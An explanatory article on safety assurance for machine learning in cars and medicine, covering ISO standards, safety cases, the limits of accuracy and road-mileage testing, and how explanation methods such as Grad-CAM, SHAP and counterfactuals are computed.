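# Explainability and other quality measures for safety-critical machine learning

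## How safety is argued, and what accuracy leaves out

Safety-critical machine learning is the use of trained models in systems whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as automated cars, aircraft and medical scanners. Engineers and regulators ask for several qualities in these systems beyond a good test score. One is explainability, which means that a given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. Others include robustness to small changes in the input, and stated confidence that matches how often the model is right. The topic draws on safety engineering, which starts from written requirements and ends with evidence that a product meets them, and on machine learning, in which developers start from data and usually measure success by accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right.

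Automated driving uses machine learning in a safety-critical product. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) divide an ADS into perception, planning and control. They expect perception and planning to use machine learning, while conventional algorithms can operate the steering and brakes. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A typical one locates pedestrians in camera images.

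### From hazard to evidence

A hypothetical emergency brake that uses radar and ordinary code, with no machine learning, illustrates how engineers show that conventional vehicle software is safe. They begin by identifying hazards for the whole car. For example, the brake might fire at full force on an open motorway, causing the driver behind to run into the car. From this hazard they derive a safety requirement, for instance that the software must never command full braking unless two independent radar readings agree. The design turns this requirement into a routine a programmer can build, which compares the readings and blocks the command when they differ.

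Verification then proceeds in the reverse order, from the single routine to the whole car. Testers feed contradictory readings to the routine on its own, then to the assembled brake unit, and finally try to provoke the original hazard with the car on a track. Engineers call this scheme the V-model because the steps form a V when drawn with specification running down the left side and testing up the right. Each test checks the work against the document at the same height on the left. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the V-model as the reference process in its ISO 26262 series, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) also defines four integrity levels, from A to D, with D placing the strictest requirements on a part.

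Safety work produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim, such as "this brake does not fire without cause", rests on narrower claims, which rest in turn on test reports, analyses and review records. A sceptical reviewer can trace any claim down to its evidence and judge whether that evidence is good enough.

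Engineers call an ADS's stated environment its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. An ODD can specify the geographical area, the types of road, the traffic and the top speed. A safety claim holds only inside the ODD, so a vague ODD makes the claim vague. In 2019 Kuwajima and colleagues could find no standard way to define an ODD for automated driving, because the variety of roads, traffic lights and road users has no natural limit.

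### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. For example, a solder joint in a car's camera cracks, the image freezes, and the car keeps driving based on an old picture of an empty road. Engineers know how to look for such faults and contain them, such as by adding a second camera or checking that the image is still changing.

Even with the camera intact and the code running as its programmer intended, the detector could still miss a man in a dark raincoat who steps out from behind a parked van. (Both this case and the previous one are illustrations, not recorded accidents.) The cause would be a functional insufficiency, a limit in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such insufficiencies, as a separate standard that complements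 ISO 26262. The insufficiency lies in the specification if it never covered people half hidden by vans, and in performance if it did but the detector cannot cope. In the standard's terms, the rain and the van are triggering conditions.

ISO points out that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, whereas the raincoat case involves no deviation. It acknowledges that a reader could still see the case as a design error, which ISO 26262 has always covered. The remedies also differ. Engineers may have to restrict what the vehicle does, require a better sensor, test under deliberately introduced triggering conditions, or watch for incidents after the car is on sale. ISO lists several causes of such hazards, including a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly, weak robustness to variation in sensor input, and unexpected behaviour from decision-making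 algorithms. It adds that these are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

### Where a learned component fails to fit

Learned components do not fit the V-model. Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts maker DENSO, traced the misfit to four things that machine learning models lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

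The requirement in the brake example could be written in a sentence, but nobody can specify "detect pedestrians" that way, because pedestrians vary in age, carry bags and may be hidden by umbrellas. Developers instead collect images to use in place of a written requirement, without anyone having decided what the images should contain. They usually make this worse by splitting one pool of data into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but how closely either matches conditions on the road is unknown or simply assumed. Traffic also changes over the years, so a fixed test set becomes less representative.

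Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the test data as the requirements specification. Developers would first decide which conditions the system will encounter and in what proportions, then collect images to match. The idea is sensible but laborious. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, had 1,469 entries when they wrote, so a test set that covered every pair would need more than a million combinations.

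The design is also hard to justify. An engineer can read the comparison routine in the brake and see why it blocks the command. A neural network has parameters instead of such routines, and no engineer chose their values. Kuwajima and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because the network's performance comes from fitting more parameters than a person could set by hand. They ask developers to record the model structure, training data, settings and random number seeds. These records let someone repeat the training but do not explain why any single parameter has its value. Changes are difficult for the same reason. A programmer who repairs one routine can retest the parts that depend on it, but retraining a network on a few hundred new pictures of cyclists can alter its behaviour on pedestrians, so the old test reports cannot be relied on for the retrained model.

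Lack of interpretability means that engineers can read every number inside a neural network and still not understand what it is doing. They can trace a failure in a conventional brake routine to a line of code. There is no such line when a neural network fails to detect a man in a raincoat, so developers have to guess whether the coat, the rain or a nearby van caused the error, and they know just as little about why the network's correct detections succeed.

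Researchers have shown that noise too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Ordinary test data cannot determine how vulnerable a model is, because it includes each image but not all the slightly altered versions of it. Kuwajima and colleagues describe one measure of robustness, a radius that gives how much a given image can be disturbed with the model still answering correctly.

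These findings date from 2019 and rest on a literature review and reasoning about the development process, not on experiments with a car. Still, the ISO committee behind the 2022 standard also identified robustness as a concern, and the account of requirements and design follows fairly directly from how training works. Interpretability is only one of the four deficiencies. When all four were compared against an existing software quality standard, missing requirements and weak robustness caused most of the problems. Explanation methods, however good, do little to fix either.

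### A detector that is 99% accurate

A numerical example shows how much an average can hide. Kuwajima and colleagues give a sample environment specification in which 40% of the data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images follows that mix, with one pedestrian in each image. The miss rates in the table are invented.

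| Condition | Images | Miss rate (invented) | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Fine night | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |
| Rainy day | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Rainy night | 1,000 | 5.5% | 55 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |

The detector finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians, so its maker can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But it misses people eleven times as often on rainy nights as in any other condition, and rainy-night images make up a tenth of the total but account for more than half of the misses. Suppose a rival misses 0.2% of pedestrians in the three easier conditions and 7.2% on rainy nights. Its average miss rate is 0.9%, compared with 1% for the first detector, so a buyer who goes by accuracy would prefer it, even though it misses more people on rainy nights, when detection matters most.

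The 99% also depends on the mix of conditions in the images. If the developers had collected their data in a dry region, with rainy nights making up 1% of the images, the same detector would have scored 99.45%. In a wet northern winter, with rainy nights at 30%, it would have scored 98%. Without a requirements specification that states the mix of conditions, an accuracy figure can't be taken as a claim about performance on the road.

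Kuwajima and colleagues write that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in a safety-critical system, so they set separate targets for each condition. In their example, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, but 85% of each on a rainy night, because pedestrians are common in fine daylight and vehicles are common in the rain after dark. These percentages are placeholders and are far too low for a real car. A reviewer might also object that the pedestrian target falls just when pedestrians are hardest to see. Stating the targets separately lets the reviewer see and challenge that trade-off, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

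Even a miss rate for each condition does not show how safe a system is. A camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and a radar may detect someone the camera misses. But misses tend to come in runs, because a dark coat that hides a pedestrian from the detector in one frame is still there in the next. The safety case therefore has to argue how misses in 5.5% of images translate into a number of people hit.

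Road driving alone is an impractical way to show that a finished car is safe. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) estimates that statistically significant results would take from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what one wants to show. Strictly, the driving would have to start again whenever the model was retrained. The paper therefore suggests simulation and test tracks for rare situations, and calls for more kinds of measurement on the model itself. Besides accuracy, it lists memory use, running time, robustness to adversarial noise, ease of verification, and how readily people can analyse or interpret the model, which explanations are meant to help with.

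### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

Writers use these three words loosely, sometimes for the same thing. Kuwajima and colleagues call the missing quality "interpretability" in the text of their 2019 paper and "transparency" in its tables. ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification, notes this inconsistency and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. Its definition, given at the head of this section, is a property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Because the definition includes the audience, it makes little sense to call a system explainable without saying to whom. A plot that satisfies the developer of a pedestrian detector may not help a crash investigator.

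Interpretability is used more narrowly. In the March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC call a model inherently interpretable if its structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A short list of braking rules would qualify, but a network with millions of parameters usually would not, even if its maker published them all, because readers still could not follow them. Transparency means giving the right people appropriate information about the system, such as its limitations, data sources and design choices. A manufacturer can be transparent about a detector that nobody understands by sharing its test results for rainy nights and admitting that the cause of the missed detections is unknown.

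The draft's most useful distinction for safety is between a rationale, which is the information the system actually based its decision on, and a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it.

Suppose an automated car brakes before a crossing when a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb and the brake lights of the car in front have just come on. "It braked because a pedestrian was crossing" is a good justification, since a pedestrian on the crossing is enough reason to brake. But if the learned component was responding to the brake lights, then the lights are the rationale, and the sentence about the pedestrian is false as an account of what happened inside the car. Any accuracy test would count the braking as a success, even though the car might not brake for a pedestrian when there is no car in front.

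A justification helps people judge whether the car was right to brake, but only a rationale gives grounds for predicting what the car will do when the scene changes, and a safety case is mostly about scenes that nobody has tested. The draft defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in a way that humans can understand, so a supplier could meet the definition with justifications alone. Anyone who receives an explanation as safety evidence therefore has to check which of the two it is.

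### The claim of 2017

In December 2017, Kuwajima and Tanaka presented a method for generating explanations from an image classifier in a short paper, *Network Analysis for Explanation*. They wrote that performance is not sufficient for safety-critical systems such as automated driving, and called explainability one of the keys to quality. They also wrote that "there is no basic consensus on the set of quality indicators other than performance". A quality indicator is a measurable property that people use to judge whether a component is good enough for its use.

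That sentence was a remark in an introduction, not based on a survey of engineers or standards, and it is now almost nine years old. It would be out of date only if engineers, standards bodies and regulators named broadly the same indicators, agreed on how to measure them, and had some idea of what value is good enough for, say, a car on a rainy night. A long list of desirable qualities would not be enough, since Kuwajima and his co-authors could draw one up themselves within a year.

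## Why safety engineers ask for explanations

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) names seven main challenges in certifying a learned component, including explainability, data quality, robustness and verifiability. The working group behind this white paper included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, so the demand for explainability does not come only from researchers who develop explanation methods. An explanation can contribute to a safety case in three ways. It can expose a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, support the claim that test results carry over to untested conditions, or help people oversee the system in use.

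### Three jobs for an explanation

Ordinary testing reveals a fault only when the system gives a wrong answer. An explanation of what the learned component responded to could reveal that a car braked for brake lights instead of pedestrians, even when braking was the right action.

Engineers rely on two assumptions, which they rarely write down, when they apply test results for conventional software to new conditions. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), where XAI means explainable AI, reports that a certification expert named both. The uniformity hypothesis is that one test value represents a whole class of similar inputs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a skilled programmer does not write code that fails at random. For example, if a brake routine blocks the command when two radar readings differ by two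 metres and when they differ by four, a tester assumes that it also does so at three, and can read the code to check.

Neither assumption holds for a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rain. Testers try evenly spaced values and find the network safe at all but three isolated points. They cannot tell from these results how far the unsafe region around each point extends, or whether there are other unsafe regions between the values they tried. If they knew how the network used each input, they could sort conditions into classes that it treats alike and test a few from each. This is much harder than using explanations to find faults, because one revealing explanation can expose a fault, but a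 claim about a whole class needs an explanation that holds for every case in it, including those nobody has looked at.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of oversight: predicting and preventing dangerous decisions, and working out afterwards what went wrong. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, points out that projects weigh the two differently. One project may have to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another cannot tolerate any accident and mainly needs to predict what the model will do. A doctor can read an explanation next to each diagnosis and decide whether to accept the diagnosis. Nobody has time to read an explanation when a car must brake within a second, and Ward and Habli suggest that the car may need to provide one only after an incident.

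### Where explanations enter the safety case

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York designed AMLAS, a process for building a learned component and its safety case at the same time. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that engineers fill in with their own system and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process yields. Ward and Habli, also at York, listed what explanations can contribute at four points in development and use. The table combines AMLAS with their list.

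| AMLAS stage | What engineers produce | What explanations can add |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, taken from the hazards of the whole system | Nothing yet, but engineers record which people will check the output |
| Requirements | Requirements they can measure on the model | A requirement for interpretability, if safety depends on it |
| Data management | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification | Signs of gaps or imbalance in the data |
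| Model learning | A chosen model and a log of the decisions behind it | Help with design and with tracing errors |
| Verification | Independent tests or proofs for each requirement | Causes of weak performance |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and monitoring in use | Reasons for single decisions, including after an accident |

At the requirements stage, engineers decide whether they need explanations. They start with what the component must do, such as identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. They then turn this into a measurable requirement, for example that no box the model draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Hawkins and colleagues demand performance and robustness requirements in every case, but they call interpretability a "soft constraint" and accept it as a safety requirement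 only if engineers can link it clearly to a safety outcome. A team could therefore complete an AMLAS safety case for an emergency brake without producing any explanations.

A team that sets such a requirement has to verify it, and a test score may not be enough. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts judge the explanations. Their example is a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Testers could check whether clinicians can interpret the maps without seeing the diagnoses.

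Ward and Habli work through the same system to illustrate their own argument pattern, which covers only interpretability. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and three narrower claims support it:

- The method is right: it gives the kind of explanation that the top claim calls for, with enough fidelity, meaning that it matches what the model actually does.
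- The context is right: the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

In the eye system, clinicians see the map alongside each diagnosis. They know the format because they normally examine the tissues before reaching a diagnosis. Fidelity is easy to argue because the second network uses the map to make the diagnosis, so the map is not an explanation constructed afterwards.

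Ward and Habli acknowledge that this argument leaves both networks uninterpreted. A clinician can check the map against the scan and catch a mistake by the first network, so the map is useful for oversight and for finding faults. But the clinician can't tell why the first network drew a boundary where it did, or which part of the map led the second to recommend an urgent referral. The map therefore gives little support to claims about how the system will perform with patients or scanners unlike those in the tests. Ward and Habli also left trying the pattern with practitioners to future work.

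### Taking patients off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses explanations as evidence at several points in one safety argument. The model predicts whether a ventilated intensive-care patient will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

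The team first compared six types of model by a score for how well each separates patients who are ready from those who are not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923. Logistic regression, which is simple enough that a person can read its weights, came next at 0.827. The team chose the network and accepted that they would need post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after training. They recorded this trade-off as a separate claim in their safety argument.

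The team also doubted some of the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon, and a network that learned from their records might repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed, where the one trained on the doubtful records had wrongly judged the patient ready to have the tube removed. To examine this error, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from the doubtful group, and the team excluded the whole group.

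The accuracy figures alone would hardly have prompted that decision. But the detailed evidence comes from a single test patient, and the team suspected the group before they looked. Three out of 15 is also meaningful only if the group makes up much less than a fifth of the training data.

Jia and colleagues checked whether the chosen network relied on sensible information by scoring how much each input contributed to the output. They averaged these scores, called attributions, over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation scored highest, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied and the ventilator's mode. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with clinicians' expectations and with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. But an average can hide exceptions, as the 99% accuracy figure hid the rainy nights. Gender could matter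 a great deal for a small group of patients and still have an average score close to zero.

To test robustness, the team generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that reverse the prediction. They produced three for a 78-year-old woman for whom the network had predicted continued ventilation. Each changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which suggests that one faulty reading would not have changed the prediction. But three examples cannot rule out a smaller change that the method missed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that results from one patient do not show that the model is robust, and they mark this branch of the argument as unfinished.

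They advocate explanations as a valuable part of the safety case, but conclude that explanations cannot assure safety alone. They also conclude that a system like theirs would often need clinical trials, which measure performance, before doctors used it.

### The case for judging by results

Some people would ask for little beyond evidence that a system works. Doctors have prescribed many drugs because trials showed that they worked, long before anyone knew how. Driving examiners assess how candidates drive without examining how their brains work. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in 2019. One of the experts who spoke to Fresz and colleagues similarly suggested that using AI in traffic is sensible if it is likely to reduce injuries and deaths. Another, with a background in neuroscience, thought that people expect more of AI than humans could ever deliver. When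 people explain a snap decision afterwards, they give a justification that may not match their real motive.

The argument is strong where results are plentiful and the product stays the same. A drug trial can count outcomes in thousands of patients, and the molecule does not change after approval. Human drivers are harder to compare with an automated car. Examiners can rely on a short test because they already know a lot about people, for instance that anyone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. Drivers also don't share one another's blind spots, whereas a fleet of automated cars may run a single model. If that model has trouble detecting pedestrians in dark raincoats, every car in the fleet will have the same problem on the same wet night.

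These differences mean that the performance view depends on whether engineers can collect enough results before they put the public at risk. For road deaths, engineers can calculate how many results they need. The differences don't show that explanations work.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, made this calculation, starting from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, and that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. Over n hundred million miles, the fleet would cause 1.09n deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none at all would be e^(−1.09n). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, its operator has to drive far enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

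e^(−1.09n) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / 1.09 = 2.996 / 1.09 ≈ 2.75

The required distance is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Allowing for one death, the same method gives about 435 million miles, and for two deaths about 578 million.

Even a good fleet could easily fail the test of 275 million miles without a death. The table uses the same formula to show how often fleets of different quality would pass.

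| True death rate of the fleet | Average deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no death |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

An operator could try to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers by driving them far enough without a death. Even if the cars were twice as safe, they would fail this test more than three times in four. To show it reliably, the operator would have to drive much further and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence on deaths and injuries.

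Crashes are much more common than deaths, so an operator can compare crash rates sooner. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read one million miles off the graph in Kalra and Paddock's report. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year at 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the comparison works only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human fleet. The human average includes driving on icy country roads and drunk driving at two in the morning. If a driverless service operates only in a few dry city districts, its operator needs to compare it with people driving in those districts at the same hours.

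The same arithmetic applies to an operator's published mileage. After 100 million miles without a death, a fleet's true rate could still be as high as 3.0 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, nearly three times the human figure. That is enough mileage to compare rates of ordinary collisions. But a low collision rate does not establish a low death rate, because a car can avoid the minor collisions that people cause in slow traffic and still fail to detect a man in a raincoat.

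### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same for all 275 million miles. If a company updated its driving model every three months, and each car covered 12,500 miles in that time, it would need 22,000 cars to collect the miles for one version before the next replaced it.

Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, including the tests of the whole system. Miles driven with the old model are evidence for the new one only as far as engineers can argue that the two behave alike where it matters. They could run both versions on recorded or simulated traffic, which is much quicker than driving, but they would have to show that any simulator they use is realistic enough. They could also check whether both versions rely on the same features of the same scenes, which would be a reason to expect similar behaviour in traffic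 that neither has been tested on. This check requires explanations of both versions. Jia and colleagues say that developers should generate explanations again whenever they update a model, because the old ones no longer describe it.

A regulator who accepted only road results would have to discard the previous version's miles at each update or assume, without evidence, that the new version behaves similarly. Explanations might solve this problem if they are faithful enough to reveal a real difference between the versions.

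### What practitioners expected in early 2024

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI, certification or both about how well explanations work in practice. The interviews ran from January to March 2024, and all the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and all of them already worked on related topics, so their unanimous view that explainability is important is unsurprising and less informative than their reservations.

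The interviewees had the most success using explanations to find faults. They described errors that explanations had exposed in existing systems, and said they had also used explanations during development to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible. Yet most projects had no explanation methods in their standard process, partly because clients saw too little value in them to pay. Developers often picked a method because it was easy to install. Many used SHAP, a popular attribution tool, although they knew of the criticism and doubted its reliability. Some methods gave results that developers could not reproduce, and different methods sometimes explained the same decision differently, with no way to tell which was right.

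The interviewees were more sceptical about oversight. Projects had failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations, or because experts had no time to work with them. Three interviewees complained that researchers seem to want a complete explanation for every decision, even though a doctor typically needs one only in particular cases.

The interviewees disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to have little influence, either because regulators would set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex systems are too unreliable and intricate to be useful. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that anything that finds defects early belongs in certification. They still saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that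 a model has a stated property). Almost all the interviewees doubted that explainability could ever be truly measured, at least without user studies.

These opinions are more than two and a half years old, and 15 people from overlapping professional circles cannot represent all engineers. The interviewees were judging the tools available at the time, and some hoped for more from newer methods for searching for human concepts inside a network or tracing its computations step by step.

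Two of them raised a problem that better tools may not remove. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. That is reasonable for a braking test on a track, where false evidence would usually mean fraud or carelessness. But a post-hoc explanation can be wrong even when everyone involved was honest and careful. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that the explanation is correct, or certifiers would have to learn enough about explanation methods to check how the manufacturer produced it. Fresz and colleagues thought such a guarantee was hardly possible with 2024 methods.

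## How explanations of a trained model are computed

To check a manufacturer's explanation, a certifier has to know how the manufacturer produced it. Two methods can explain the same braking decision differently and both be correct, because they compute different things. One might show which part of the camera image raised the score for "pedestrian", and the other what would have to change in the scene for the car to keep driving. Most methods are post-hoc, which means engineers can apply them to a trained model without retraining it. Engineers can instead build a model whose workings people can follow from the start.

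### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed to a model's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a popular way to make one for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly it responded at each place in the image. Filters in the last convolutional layers tend to respond to parts of objects, such as legs or wheels, and their feature maps still preserve position.

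The engineer supplies an image and picks an output to explain, such as the score y for "pedestrian". The network first computes this score as usual. Software then works backwards from the score to the last convolutional layer and calculates how much y would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. Averaging these slopes over the Z cells of feature map k gives the map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

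Here A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j. A positive weight means that a stronger response from filter k would, on average, raise the pedestrian score. The heat map L adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network had only two filters, one for legs with a weight of 0.5 and one for lane markings with a weight of −0.2. In a cell where the leg filter responds with 4 and the marking filter with 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the heat map highlights the cell. In a cell with no leg response and a marking response of 3, the total is −0.6, which the heat map shows as zero.

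Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. An older approach covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each, which typically takes at least ten times as much computing. But Grad-CAM's heat map is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels, so a distant pedestrian might fit inside one. The team sharpens the heat map by multiplying it by the output of a pixel-level method.

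Replacing negative totals with zero matters most when a detector misses someone. If it misses a man in a dark raincoat, an engineer can still request the "pedestrian" heat map, which will show whatever raised the "pedestrian" score. But if the coat lowered that score, its region is set to zero, just like an irrelevant patch of sky.

### Putting words to a network's features

Kuwajima and Tanaka objected that a heat map shows which areas matter to a model but not how the model gets from them to an answer. Their 2017 method describes the network's features in words. They demonstrated it on CaffeNet, an image classifier whose last convolutional layer has 256 filters. The method has four steps:

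1. For each image, take the strongest response of each filter, scale it by that filter's average, and mark the filter as activated if the result exceeds a threshold.
2. For each class, count how often each filter is activated across the training images, and keep the most frequent ones.
3. For a new image, look up the frequent filters of the class that the network has predicted, and keep those that the image also activates.
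4. Turn this overlap into text, using labels that people have written for each filter after looking at what activates it. List the labels of the three strongest filters at most.

Suppose pictures of dogs frequently activate filters 1, 3 and 5. If the network classifies a new picture as a dog and the picture activates filters 1, 2 and 5, the explanation consists of the labels for filters 1 and 5. Explaining a new image takes little computation, only one forward pass and a lookup. Most of the effort goes into labelling the filters, which people have to do themselves.

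Kuwajima and Tanaka simplified the task by reducing 1,000 classes to 32 and using only the 100 training images per class that CaffeNet classified most confidently. They judged the results only qualitatively, by looking at sample explanations. Some samples are informative. When CaffeNet mistook a bird on a tiled roof for a snake, the explanation included "squiggle", which fits the wavy edges of the tiles. Others are convincing mainly because the labels are loose. One reason given for an ambulance was "rubber tires or heads of birds", and such a label counts as correct if any of its alternatives appears in the picture.

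Kuwajima and Tanaka also assume, without checking, that the filters in the overlap influenced the network's answer. A filter can respond strongly to an image, and often to other images of the same class, yet carry almost no weight in the network's decision. Grad-CAM at least calculates a weight for each filter.

### Shapley values

When a model's inputs have names, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "wet road", engineers can ask how much each one contributed to the output. A standard way to answer this uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP. Many of the practitioners Fresz and colleagues interviewed used SHAP.

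Take an invented model that gives a braking score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.1 when no feature is known, 0.7 when only the pedestrian is known, 0.2 when only the wet road is known, and 0.9 when both are. The pedestrian's contribution depends on which feature the model learns first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Added by the pedestrian | Added by the wet road |
|---|---|---|
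| Pedestrian first | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Wet road first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The two attributions add up to 0.8, which is the full change in the score from 0.1 to 0.9. For M features, the attribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

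Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only formula for additive attributions that meets three conditions. The attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output and its score when no features are known. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall. This result is a good reason to use the formula once f(S) is defined, but it doesn't determine how f(S) should be defined.

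Most models cannot compute a score with an input missing, so SHAP, in principle, averages the model's output over the values the missing feature could take, given the known features. This requires knowing how features occur together, so practical versions often assume that the features are independent. The software might then fill in a dry road for a scene in heavy rain, and the model's output for such impossible scenes affects the attributions.

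Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so computing time rises steeply. The ventilator model of Jia and colleagues has 25 inputs, which give about 33.6 million combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version samples some combinations and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Sampling is one reason two runs can give different attributions for the same decision. Engineers can apply the method to images by treating patches of pixels as features.

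### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the model's decision. It can show whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian, which cannot be inferred from an attribution of 0.65 for the pedestrian. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it if the income had been £45,000.

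To find the smallest such change, software keeps the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that is close to the original x but gives a chosen output y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output is far from the target, and the second when the new input is far from the original. The software adjusts x′ with the optimisation methods used to train networks, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, and the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations. Each explanation therefore needs many runs of the model, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run and a partial backward pass.

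The outcome depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, one answer raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Test scores vary far more than grade averages, so a huge jump in grades counted as a small change. The team then divided each change by the feature's typical variation in the data and added up the results:

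d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. For the same student, the search now raised the test score from 18.3 to 34.9 and left the grades unchanged. It also changed the race of the two Black students in the sample to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

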